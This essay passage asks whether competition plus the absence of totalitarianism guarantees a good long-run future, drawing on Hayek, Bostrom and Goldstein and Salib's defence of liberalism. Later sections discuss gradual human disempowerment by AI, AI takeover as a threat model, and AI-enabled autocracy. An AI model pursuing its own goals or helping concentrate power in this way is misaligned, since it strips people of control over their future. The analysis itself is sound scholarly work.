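# Whether preserving competition and avoiding totalitarianism suffices for a morally good long-run future

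## The claim, and how a case can test it

People who think about the long-run future, meaning the next several thousand years and beyond, often worry that humanity might die out or that one tyrant might take permanent control of everything. Many assume that if we avoid both, the future will mostly go well without special effort, because independent states, firms and individuals will keep competing, better ways of doing things will replace worse ones, and life will keep improving as it has for a few centuries. The core of that outlook is the sufficiency claim, which holds that preserving competition and avoiding totalitarian control are together enough for a morally good long-run future. Long-term liberalism, Goldstein and Salib's view that markets and democracy should govern the far future, is closely related.

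Critics of the claim dispute that preserving competition and avoiding totalitarianism is enough for a good future. Competition rewards whatever gains power and resources, which may not be what makes a world worth living in. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes futures full of intelligent, complex organisation, with nobody in overall charge, from which everything that people value has gradually disappeared.

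### Where the two conditions come from

Pairing competition with freedom from tyranny goes back to the liberal economists of the 1930s. Will Davies, who has written a history of neoliberal thought, names Friedrich Hayek in London, the "ordoliberals" in Freiburg and Henry Simons in Chicago. They valued markets above all because competition, as Davies puts it, "conserved the uncertainty of the future", because no authority could settle in advance who would win. They wanted the state to protect that openness, partly through antitrust law.

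Hayek (1944) gives the best-known statement of the idea in *The Road to Serfdom*. He argued that communism and fascism have different goals, but both want to organise the whole of society and all its resources for a single end, and both refuse to recognise any sphere in which a person's own ends are supreme. This is what he meant by "totalitarian", then a new word. He wrote that socialists of the Left and of the Right shared a "common hostility to competition".

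Hayek argues that economic planning leads step by step to total control. A central plan has to divide scarce resources among rival needs, so the planner must rank every need of every person. No society has an ethical code complete enough to supply such a ranking, and no mind could survey all the needs. Voters may well agree on having a plan without agreeing on which one; Hayek compares them to people who commit to a journey together before settling where to go. Parliament gets stuck, the public loses patience, and experts take over and impose their own ranking on everyone else. By then the state holds the means to almost any end a private person might have.

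Hayek thought state control of the economy became dangerous at a rather low level. He cited an official estimate that by 1928 central and local authorities in Germany directly controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income, and he thought this already gave them indirect control of almost the whole of economic life. Some welfare states have since spent comparable shares and stayed democracies, which counts against that part of the argument. Benzecry, Jensen and Smith (2025), in *The Socialists' Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom*, find that socialist scholars, like liberals, worried about what planning might do to democratic freedoms, and conclude that Hayek turned their worry into a well-defined hypothesis.

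According to the Hoover Institution's *The Mont Pèlerin Society*, Hayek brought together a small group of like-minded thinkers in 1947, including the economists Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman and the philosopher Karl Popper. The Mont Pelerin Society's *Statement of Aims* attributes the erosion of liberty partly to a declining belief in private property and the competitive market. It adds that without the diffused power associated with these institutions, it is "difficult to imagine a society in which freedom may be effectively preserved" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Mont Pelerin Society*).

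That sentence means that competition is necessary for freedom. The sufficiency claim requires the converse, that competition secures freedom, and also that freedom brings about the rest of what is good. Hayek did not go that far. He wanted "a carefully thought-out legal framework" around competition, and he listed harms that markets do not prevent even with such a framework, such as deforestation, some methods of farming, and factory smoke and noise. In those cases the property owner does not bear the damage, and Hayek accepted that some form of direct regulation would be needed.

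### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says that competition without tyranny is enough could mean at least three things, and they need different kinds of evidence.

On the definitional reading, "good" just means whatever wins in free competition, so no example could refute the claim. Bostrom thinks few people would endorse this reading openly, though he suspects it survives as a vague deference to the natural order. He objects that if a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its success would not be good.

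Attributing this reading to Hayek would be a mistake, because in his late book *The Fatal Conceit* he denied that traditions which survive group selection are necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted so long. Reason's *The Moral Glue* quotes the passage. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2013) collects similar passages, including the statement that "Evolution cannot be just" and a warning that habits which spread because they fed more people did not necessarily make anyone happier.

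Once winning and goodness are separated, whether they go together is a question of fact. On the reliability reading they usually do, so competition without tyranny is a dependable sign of a good outcome. The obvious support for this is the historical record. Bostrom calls a broad version of this argument the Panglossian view, on which the past success of biological and cultural evolution gives good grounds for expecting that success to continue. He has two objections to it.

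One of Bostrom's objections is that Earth's long run of success may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before any thinking observers evolve. Every observer would still live on a planet with a long run of success behind it. Earth's record would therefore look the same whether such success was normal or rare, so we cannot tell from it which is true. This objection is strong against arguments from the deep evolutionary past, but much weaker against arguments from the rise in living standards since 1800, because people would have been around to observe that period whether or not living standards rose. His other objection, that even a robust trend may depend on conditions that will not last, matters more for the recent period.

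Hayek offers a mechanism, which is better support than a track record. Under competition, prices pass on scattered information that no central office could collect, and people can act on it for their own purposes. But the mechanism works only if owners gain from all the good their property does and suffer for all the harm it causes. Where this condition fails, the reliability reading loses its best argument. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek claimed much less than a guarantee, only that an understanding of cultural evolution should "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules".

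On the policy reading, keeping competition and preventing tyranny is the best thing anyone can do, whether or not the result is good. This reading is the closest to what Hayek argued in 1944. He granted that freedom would not always bring benefits and that compulsion might sometimes make people richer, for instance if a country could build better and cheaper cars by making everyone drive the same one. But he argued that nobody can predict which of many experiments will succeed, so society should leave room for all of them. To refute this position, an opponent has to show that an alternative would have done better, even after counting its own risks. A bad outcome alone is not enough. The position is also barely a claim of sufficiency, since the best of several poor options can still end badly.

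### Competition, selection and the singleton

Competition, in the broad sense used here, is rivalry for things that not everyone can have, such as land, customers, votes or converts, especially where winning makes it easier to win again. Competitive selection is the process by which agents, institutions or values that gain power and resources become more common, whatever their moral worth. This can happen without anyone intending it. If firms that give no holidays grow faster than firms that do, most people will eventually work without holidays, even if every manager likes holidays.

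Hayek's competitors operate under a law that somebody enforces, but rival states have no such authority above them, and neither would civilisations around different stars. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi distinguishes competition that an actor set up on purpose from competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions. Elections and consumer markets can be part of a future that people have chosen. He calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The good record of markets under law is therefore rather weak evidence about competition that nobody polices.

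Totalitarianism is rule by one authority that controls nearly all of life and tolerates no rival centre of power within its territory. A state can be totalitarian without dominating the world, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were while they were rivals. A world of competing totalitarian states would therefore preserve competition but fail to avoid totalitarianism.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton, the opposite of top-level rivalry, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent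 space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

How many final authorities there are and how much of life they control are thus separate questions:

| | Controls nearly all of life | Leaves much of life alone |
|---|---|---|
| One highest authority | World dictatorship | Democratic world republic |
| Several rival authorities | Competing totalitarian states | Competing liberal states |

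The sufficiency claim is mainly about the bottom right-hand cell. A world republic with markets and free elections would also have competition and no tyranny, which is a problem for anyone who thinks every world authority threatens both conditions. The level at which a case has competition therefore matters. Bostrom's argument that only a singleton could control a harmful evolutionary trend concerns rivalry at the top level, so competition between shops does not answer it.

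### What would make the outcome bad

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, so they would judge some futures differently. On a preference view, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Hedonists count only pleasure and suffering. Others hold that some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, are worth having whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. Bostrom lists many things that people enjoy for their own sake and on which much of life's meaning arguably depends, including humour, love, art, scientific discovery, parenting and sport.

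Assadi mentions software minds that competition might push towards more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. The joyful workers have good lives by a hedonist's standard, and they probably get what they want. But if work has squeezed out friendship and curiosity, someone who believes in objective goods will think their lives lack a great deal. A hedonist will think the fearful workers have bad lives, but someone who judges lives by whether preferences are satisfied could think them good or bad, since these workers most want to perform well and they do.

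A further difficulty is that competition can change preferences. People alive before a long contest might have hated its result, while those alive at the end are content with it. Assadi compares an evolutionary future with what the dominant actors beforehand would have chosen, and he says explicitly that such a future may still be worth choosing. The fact that nobody would have chosen an outcome is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't show that the outcome is bad.

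A future might be bad because it contains more misery than happiness or, by a stricter standard, because it falls far short of what was possible, even if it is pleasant. Bostrom applies the stricter standard. He imagines conscious beings with interests of their own who survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while efficient competitors without such interests take an ever larger share of all resources. He calls this a disaster because of the lost opportunity. A reader who asks only that there be plenty of good lives might disagree. Views that give priority to preventing suffering add another complication. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, holds Darwinian competition ultimately responsible for all the suffering in the world, yet thinks that ending it on the large scale would probably not end suffering. For him, the fact that competition had failed would not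 by itself be a reason to choose the alternative.

### The test

A case counts against the sufficiency claim only if competition persists, no one rules totally, and the outcome is still bad. Extinction does not count, because no competitors remain. A struggle that ends in world dictatorship does not count either, because it breaks the second condition. It may show that the two conditions are hard to maintain together, which is a serious practical worry, but it does not show that they would be insufficient if they lasted. Cases in which a condition only nearly holds carry less weight, and how much less depends on whether the missing part caused the harm.

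If "real" competition includes whatever laws would have prevented a given harm, the claim is true by definition and no case can test it. Its defenders could answer every bad result by saying that the competition was not real. Hayek could reasonably assume a legal framework, but anyone who relies on it has to describe it in advance and say who will enforce it.

A single sound counterexample refutes the claim taken strictly. A critic of the reliability reading needs either many such cases or a reason to expect them to recur, and a critic of the policy reading needs a better option. Imagined futures can show that a bad outcome is possible, but showing that it is likely takes more. Bostrom says that his scenarios support agnosticism about where evolution leads, and he does not predict that they will happen.

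Competition can also do harm, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is a negative-sum race, in which every participant ends up worse off, by its own standards, than under an available agreement. For example, two hostile states build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. The remedy is an agreement that both sides can trust. That may be very hard to get, but everyone involved has a reason to want it.

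In the other kind of contest, good values are at a disadvantage even if no resources are wasted. Suppose one ruler refuses to lie or exploit people, and a rival is willing to do either. If lying and exploitation bring an advantage, the first ruler loses ground, and the rival has no reason to sign a treaty against them. Whether good values actually have this built-in disadvantage depends on whether the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the idea that agents with good values can copy any rival's method of gaining resources.

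A negative-sum race seems easier to judge without a moral theory than a case where good values lose to bad ones, because the racers themselves condemn it. We still have to consider everyone the race affects, since two shops in a price war would both like to stop, but their customers would be worse off if they did. When good values lose to bad ones, the winner has no complaint, so we can call the result bad only by a standard independent of the winner's preferences. This case is also harder to remedy, because somebody has to restrain a party that does not agree to restraint. A power strong enough to do that everywhere is the kind that the second condition, avoiding totalitarianism, is meant to keep from becoming total.

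## A defence: markets and democracy for the far future

In August 2026 Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, published *Liberalism Forever*, a long defence of ordinary liberal institutions as a way to run the far future. They argue that people who write about the long run have put too much effort into picturing ideal outcomes and too little into the institutions that lead societies towards or away from disaster. They would keep markets and elected government even for a civilisation spread across much of the reachable universe, where humans and AI systems trade with one another and planets belong to loose federations.

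Goldstein and Salib use Karl Marx as a cautionary example. He saw real trends in early industrial economies, including pressure on wages and the concentration of capital, and he predicted a crisis that would require a wholly new system. Instead, wages rose, and democracies built welfare states that nobody had planned when the factories opened. Goldstein and Salib infer that liberal societies keep finding adjustments that no one could have predicted. But we can't learn from one failed prediction how often such predictions fail. Workers in Marx's day also had bargaining power because factories and armies needed them. The hardest question for this defence is whether ordinary people will still have such power.

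Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for markets and for democracy, identify the conditions each one requires, and ask whether advanced AI, explosive growth or space settlement would remove those conditions.

### What markets do well

The first argument, from Hayek, is that markets make use of information scattered among many people. A tenant may be unable to say what a quiet street is worth to her until she sees two flats, one quiet and one noisy, at different rents. Her choice then slightly affects rents, and builders respond without meeting her. Goldstein and Salib distinguish between drawing such information out of people and putting it together. Powerful computers could help a planner put it together, but they would help less in drawing it out, because much of it is tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to state it. On a stronger version of Hayek's view,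 the information does not exist until somebody faces a price and chooses.

This argument would be weaker if an AI system could predict the tenant's choice better than she could. *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast episode from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-run future, discusses that possibility. It also offers a fallback argument that even a planner with all the information could not improve on a market that works properly. The fallback rests on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into their modern form in the 1950s.

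An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if nobody could gain from any change without somebody else losing. According to the first theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium always reaches such an allocation. The proof is short. Suppose everyone trades at the same prices and ends up with the best bundle of goods they can afford. Now imagine some other division of the same goods that makes Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new bundle must cost more than she could pay, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better with the money left over. So the new bundles together cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so the totals must be equal, and the imagined division cannot exist. (If firms produce the goods, the proof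 needs one more step: firms that maximise profit have already chosen the most valuable output at those prices.)

All of this assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to move prices. It also assumes that everything people care about has a market, including goods for delivery in the future, and that no deal helps or harms outsiders except through prices. Finally, it assumes that people know what they are buying and always want a little more of something.

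According to the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient allocation if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first. People must prefer mixed bundles to extreme ones, and production must have no economies of scale. Software does not fit the latter assumption, because the first copy is expensive to produce and each further copy costs almost nothing. The redistribution must also use lump-sum transfers, which do not depend on anything a person can change. An income tax is not lump-sum, because people can reduce what they owe by earning less.

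Efficiency is a weak standard. If one man owns all the food while everyone else starves, the situation is efficient so long as he would rather keep the food. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth and welfare can diverge in this way, since an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct it. On the Forethought podcast, they treat inequality as a rather boring problem because its solution is known. That is fair as economics, but the theorem doesn't ensure that anyone will have the power or the motive to carry out the transfers, so the defence depends on democracy to make them happen.

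Their remaining argument for markets is about growth. Innovative firms profit at the expense of stagnant ones, and new ideas raise living standards far more than reallocating existing goods could. Useful ideas may run out one day, and some evidence suggests they are already getting harder to find. Goldstein and Salib reply with an extreme case in which innovation has stopped, all information problems are solved, and a superintelligent planner wants only to maximise social welfare. By the welfare theorems, the planner could at best match what a market with the right transfers would achieve, perhaps at lower administrative cost. The reply is correct within the model, but it assumes that there are no market failures and that the planner and the market both serve the same end, satisfying preferences.

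### Why market failures might shrink

The theorems hold only where markets do not fail, so Goldstein and Salib treat market failure as the crucial question. They think most kinds of market failure will become less serious.

Leaving aside who gets to own resources in space, the first problem is monopoly. A dominant firm restricts output to keep its price up, so some people go without goods they would have paid a fair price for. The authors expect such dominance to fade, because owning a resource gives nobody a monopoly on better ways of using it, and an owner who holds out for a high price encourages others to invent substitutes. They point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Standard Oil is a weak example of markets correcting themselves, since the American government broke it up in 1911. U.S. Steel is a better example because it declined even though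 the courts left it intact.

Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal, such as the factory smoke that worried Hayek. Goldstein and Salib argue that most harmful externalities are local, so a harmful act usually won't hit more people just because the total population has grown. A careless driver endangers the people on the same road, however many billions live elsewhere. The externalities that reach everyone tend to be good, above all scientific discoveries, which any number of people can use at once. The cost of a discovery per person also falls as the population rises. Better measurement should also make it easier to tax harm at the right rate.

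Carbon dioxide is an obvious exception, since it mixes through the whole atmosphere wherever it is emitted. Goldstein and Salib also create a tension in their paper when they discuss democracy, because they appeal to Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, on which new technology may put enormously destructive weapons within reach of ordinary citizens. If that is right, small groups will be able to do harm well beyond their own area, and the weapons that are supposed to keep rulers honest will also make externalities worse.

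The authors also expect bargaining to get cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase showed why this matters. Suppose a factory's smoke does its neighbours 100 units of damage, and a filter would cost 60. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it between 60 and 100 to install the filter, and both sides gain. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for it. In practice, thousands of neighbours find it too costly to organise, so the smoke continues. AI systems could cut the costs of checking quality, catching fraud, monitoring compliance and making binding promises, and more of these bargains would happen as those costs approach zero.

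This is plausible for two firms that share a river. It is less convincing for a million neighbours, each of whom would prefer that the others pay, because easy communication alone does not stop people from waiting for others to pay. Deals can also affect animals and people not yet born, who cannot bargain at all.

The remaining problem is the failure to plan ahead. Most investors today expect to be dead in a century and price assets accordingly, but someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Goldstein and Salib recognize that this does not directly help the unborn, because a selfish long-lived investor would rather put money into goods that only she will enjoy. They hope that she will also fund new technology, since she will live to benefit from faster growth, and that later generations will benefit too. But long lives would also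 prolong bad rule, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge when they mention long-lived dictators.

### What democracy adds

Some defenders of democracy argue that voters judge better as a group than individually. If each of three voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, a majority picks it about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, it does so about 98 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect this argument to weaken. If technology raises one person's accuracy to 99 per cent, a majority vote can add at most one percentage point. They put more weight on how elections affect rulers' incentives.

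The defence uses selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders keep power. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. Suppose a ruler of 1,000 people has 1,000 coins to give away, or could instead use them to build a road worth 3 coins to every resident. A dictator who depends on ten generals will give them 100 coins each and not build the road. An elected leader who depends on 501 voters could give each of them only about 2 coins, so building the road is the better way to win their support. A large winning coalition is therefore enough to make a leader favour goods that benefit everyone, even if no one is public-spirited.

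The argument from commitment draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich control taxes and the poor can revolt. When a revolt looks likely to succeed, the rich would rather share some of their wealth than lose it all, so they promise to tax themselves. But the poor know that once the threat has passed, the rich will have no reason to keep their promise. So they revolt while they still can, and the fighting destroys wealth that both sides could have used. Extending the vote solves the problem because the average voter will still set taxes after the threat has passed, and it is hard to take the vote back without a coup.

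Goldstein and Salib offer two replies to the worry that revolt could become impossible, for instance because the state has loyal machines instead of soldiers. The first is that new weapons may make citizens more dangerous to the state, but this gives citizens leverage only in a very dangerous world. The second is that AI systems with goals of their own may also want redistribution, in which case rulers will have to bargain with them. That gives rulers a reason to share wealth with AI systems, but doing so may not help anyone else.

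Democracy also allows a society to correct mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in the far future, when the range of possible policies will be wider and bad ones could last longer. It works best for mistakes that hurt voters, because voters may not object to harm that falls on beings without a vote.

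Finally, elections, legislatures and rights let groups with different values live together without fighting. In future there may be far more kinds of agent to accommodate, including enhanced humans and many sorts of AI, and conflict may do more damage. The defence also includes a cautious hope that public argument will improve people's values. A group that refuses to hear opposing views cuts itself off from potential converts, so if open discussion favours true views over merely catchy ones, the better views should spread. This argument depends mainly on that condition, and critics of the sufficiency claim dispute that open competition favours what is true and good.

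### A third condition

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* adds a third condition to the two in the sufficiency claim. Besides competition and the absence of total control, it includes democratic correction of markets. In their account, markets work because a government breaks up monopolies, taxes pollution, makes wrongdoers pay damages, funds science and moves money from rich to poor. The government does those things because it needs the votes of about half the population.

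Avoiding totalitarianism does not secure that condition. An oligarchy of a few hundred families could let firms compete and leave people alone in most of their lives, with nobody controlling everything. But the rulers' winning coalition would be tiny, so selectorate theory predicts that they would look after one another rather than build the road, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that their promises to share wealth would have little credibility. If the argument for democracy is sound, it counts against the sufficiency claim, because a society can meet both of the claim's conditions and still be badly governed.

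Democracy also needs limits on competition. Copying an AI system costs far less than raising a child, and its maker can choose its opinions. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could win an election by making copies that vote their way. Goldstein and Salib list several rules that a constitution might adopt: denying the vote to AI systems that merely do what their owners want, capping the total share of votes that AI systems hold, restricting how fast they reproduce, or requiring some random variation in the politics of new copies. Each rule stops a group from winning power by multiplying, which is a form of competitive selection. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that liberal institutions may need radical changes, so their argument is not a reason for complacency.

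The arguments are also weaker between governments than within them. An elected leader has reason to provide goods that her own voters share, but little reason to provide goods that mostly benefit voters elsewhere. Under this defence, large regions of space agree to basic constitutional rules for peaceful relations, with weaker rules for wider federations. The defence gives less detail on who would enforce those rules against a powerful planet that ignored them. Someone who claims that preserving competition and avoiding totalitarianism is enough would need to answer that question before applying the defence's conclusions to a world of rival states.

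### The limits of satisfied preferences

In the welfare theorems, welfare means preference satisfaction. Efficient markets give people what they are disposed to buy, which may or may not make them happy. Goldstein and Salib concede this more than once, noting that an efficient market could drift away from what is good as judged by a hedonist or by someone who believes in objective goods.

If all the buyers in an economy want only to enlarge their own holdings, a market that serves them is as efficient as one whose customers want music and company. Goldstein and Salib can therefore say that moral progress is not essential to their case, because on their measure selfish and even unethical traders still promote social welfare. They disagree with Carlsmith, who thinks that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who care about good things. For a reader who does not equate welfare with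 satisfied preferences, the argument gives much less reason to expect efficient markets to produce a good future.

The theorems are also limited because Pareto efficiency compares allocations only among a fixed set of people with given preferences. Over thousands of years, competition would change both who exists and what they want, and Assadi's joyful and fearful workers differ in both respects. Each group could live in a Pareto-efficient economy, and the theorems would give us no reason to prefer one economy to the other. Even someone who counts only preferences needs a further principle to decide which preferences ought to exist.

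Not every liberal defence of the long run depends on this measure. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) had earlier used the name "long-term liberalism" for a different view, that freedom should be a central goal and that we should often pay particular attention to how much freedom people in the distant future will have. Someone who holds that view can object to an efficient economy whose workers are content but have no real alternative. Goldstein and Salib have more trouble objecting, because they value liberal institutions mainly for the welfare they produce.

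### Viatopia and the ten per cent remark

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different long-run aim, which he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good outcome. He warns against plans that rest on a narrow idea of the perfect society, because some utopian movements of the twentieth century did terrible harm and we probably have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. Goldstein and Salib quote his formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

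They suspect that aiming at a threshold could mislead people. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20 per cent chance of achieving 50 per cent of the physically possible maximum value. Alternatively, society could keep its markets and elections and be certain of 45 per cent. A plan's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The example only works out as they say if a failed coup leaves nothing of value.

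| Plan | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by a well-meaning group | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Liberalism, main example | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Liberalism, weaker variant | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Liberalism, at the authors' lowest figure | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Only the seizure of power has any chance of reaching the 50 per cent threshold, so somebody who wanted above all to reach viatopia might choose it, although liberalism has four and a half times the expected value. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which plan a supporter of viatopia should prefer. But the definition does not commit MacAskill to that choice, because it sets a threshold for calling a society a viatopia, not a rule for choosing between gambles. The example also measures value against what is physically possible, while the definition refers to the best feasible future. In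 *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, which may be much less than physics allows.

Goldstein and Salib write that liberalism might achieve only 10 per cent of the value that could physically exist, and that it would still be optimal if no other institutions would do as well. This is a sensible claim about which institutions to choose, and it has the same form as the policy reading of the sufficiency claim. But if liberalism achieves only 10 per cent, it has the same expected value as the seizure of power in their own example, and the seizure would come out ahead if its chance of success were slightly above 20 per cent. If liberalism achieves 45 per cent, the seizure would need a more than 90 per cent chance of success to come out ahead.

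The harm from a failed coup could restore the gap, since failure might leave a permanent tyranny full of misery, which is worse than nothing. If failure were as bad as 10 per cent of the maximum is good, the coup's expected value would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent (a 20 per cent chance of 50, minus an 80 per cent chance of 10). So when liberalism has little success, the argument for it depends less on how well it does than on how badly the alternatives can go wrong. Hayek's defence of freedom had much the same structure.

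MacAskill is also pessimistic about where we are heading. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80 per cent, but suggests that a surviving future would on average be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. He concludes that we have more to gain by improving the future than by making survival more likely. Using his round numbers, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of that of the best feasible ones. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of a surviving future would raise it to 16 per cent. Goldstein and Salib could accept these numbers and still deny that anyone knows of institutions that would do better.

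Whether 10 per cent is good depends on the standard. A tenth of what the reachable universe could hold might mean vastly more happy people than have ever lived, which most of us would call wonderful. It would also mean losing nine tenths of what was possible, which could be a disaster by Bostrom's stricter standard. The same total might consist of quiet happiness on a few worlds, or of enormous joy minus enormous suffering, and people who give priority to preventing suffering would judge those two futures very differently. Goldstein and Salib can recommend institutions without settling these questions, but anyone who uses their argument to support the sufficiency claim must settle them, because that claim is about whether the future will be morally good.

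### Losing influence without a tyrant

Goldstein and Salib end their defence with a scenario that threatens the third condition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. Companies replace workers with AI systems because they are cheaper. As wages shrink, governments come to live off taxes on AI profits, so they depend less on their citizens and have less reason to represent them. AI systems also produce more of the culture, so ideas can spread without appealing to human interests. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies would be using their growing wealth to push the state and public opinion the other way. Every step is a sensible response to competition. The outcome may be a world that still has many firms and governments, with nobody in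 total control, but where people no longer matter to any of them.

The reply starts with voters' wish not to starve. If AI displaces most workers, nearly everyone will demand redistribution, not just a poor minority. Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxes could prevent starvation but think the economy would still turn towards activities that serve AI systems. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution also gives people purchasing power. If half of all income goes to ordinary people, half of what the economy sells has to be something they want to buy, whether humans or AI systems make it.

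Goldstein and Salib also object to the comparison with oil states. The worry that governments stop listening to citizens once they no longer tax their work comes from research on rentier states, which live off income that takes little domestic effort to earn. *Extreme power concentration* makes the same comparison and adds that such states usually have a poor political record. Goldstein and Salib return to the economist Hazem Beblawi, who held that a rentier state's income must come from abroad and that only a few citizens are needed to collect it. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, whereas a state that taxes privately owned AI systems would still depend on their owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today. If one company owned all the AI labour, Goldstein and Salib think voters could easily expropriate or regulate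 it.

These last two points do not fit together well. Owners can hold the government to account only if it can't take their machines, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to be able to. If it can, only the next election still makes the government serve the public. If it can't, the government answers to whoever owns the AI systems, which means the public only if ownership is widespread. Goldstein and Salib are right that redistribution would spread ownership, but redistribution depends on voters having power. Widespread ownership and strong elections could sustain each other indefinitely, but so could concentrated ownership and weak elections.

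A lot depends on where a society starts, and Norway is some evidence for the defence. It has a huge, largely state-controlled oil income and a responsive government. It was a settled democracy before it found the oil, and the wealth did not undo that. But Norway still needs nearly all its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a democracy that needed none of them.

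Goldstein and Salib doubt that things would go that far. People might keep an advantage in some kinds of work, if only because customers prefer a human. Even if AI systems were better at everything, it could be profitable to hire people for some tasks and free the AI systems for more valuable ones. Wages would then depend on what an AI system's time was worth elsewhere. They say this would stop working if AI systems and people competed for the same scarce inputs, such as energy or land, and people couldn't afford them. They list these as possibilities that someone should model, and leave the question open.

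No written reply to their paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The most serious difficulty is that advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive, which they discuss in their own conversation with Forethought. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need a human winning coalition. In the road example, the dictator would no longer have to pay even the ten generals. They find no obvious reason in the paper why leaders' incentives should weaken in future, but that claim holds only for leaders whom voters can still remove.

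Other writers have raised the same doubt, though not in response to *Liberalism Forever*. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, observes that democracy is a historical exception that arose under unusual conditions, which may not last. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes a "protective belt" around democracy, made up of civil society, the rule of law and well-organised parties, and raises the question of what happens to democracy if capital and computation come to do most of the valuable work. Institutions like these can outlive the conditions that produced them, though nobody knows for how long, and this partly supports Goldstein and Salib's argument.

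Some sceptics also doubt the gradual disempowerment scenario itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more important objection. Its author has not seen a version of the scenario that disempowers all humans rather than concentrating power in a few, does not depend crucially on AI systems having the wrong goals, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup that uses AI. It allows that a version with somewhat misaligned AI systems that do not seek power is distinct and worth considering.

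Gradual disempowerment would not test the sufficiency claim if it usually ended with a few people in total control. But if many competing powers remained and elections no longer mattered, the claim would be refuted, at least for anyone who thinks that outcome is bad. Goldstein and Salib could still say that long-term liberalism had not failed, because it includes democracy, which would have been lost. They would then have to explain why markets and elections, which they rely on to correct each other's faults, had failed to preserve democracy.

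## The spread of farming

Kulveit and colleagues forecast a loss of influence, but the spread of farming has already changed how almost everyone lives, and nobody chose the result.

Assadi uses farming as his historical example of competition producing an outcome that almost no one would have chosen. He calls an outcome evolutionary only if it differs greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody doesn't count, because the parties could have agreed on it in advance. Competition might lock in practices because anyone who drops them loses ground. It might also change what people want, so that even a later free choice would reflect its effects.

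People began farming about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent. According to *Spread of the Cycles*, farming arose independently at least six to ten times. By about 5,000 years ago it had replaced hunting and gathering as the main way of getting food. Jared Diamond called this "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it and Stone Age people had no means of deciding it together. Even a council of all the world's foragers could not have foreseen what planting seeds would lead to, so the result was due partly to ignorance and not only to competition.

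### How farming spread

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, distinguishes why a forager would plant anything from how farming groups outgrew the others.

A forager who starts a small plot gives up only her least rewarding foraging, such as digging for roots that yield little food for the effort. Planting a little can therefore be worthwhile even if farming yields less food per hour than foraging does on average. But this doesn't explain full-time farming, because someone who already farms most of the day collects only the best wild foods and would lose a lot by giving those up. Bowles suggests that unusual local conditions, such as good soil or scarce game, made full-time farming worthwhile for a few groups, and that it spread from them for other reasons.

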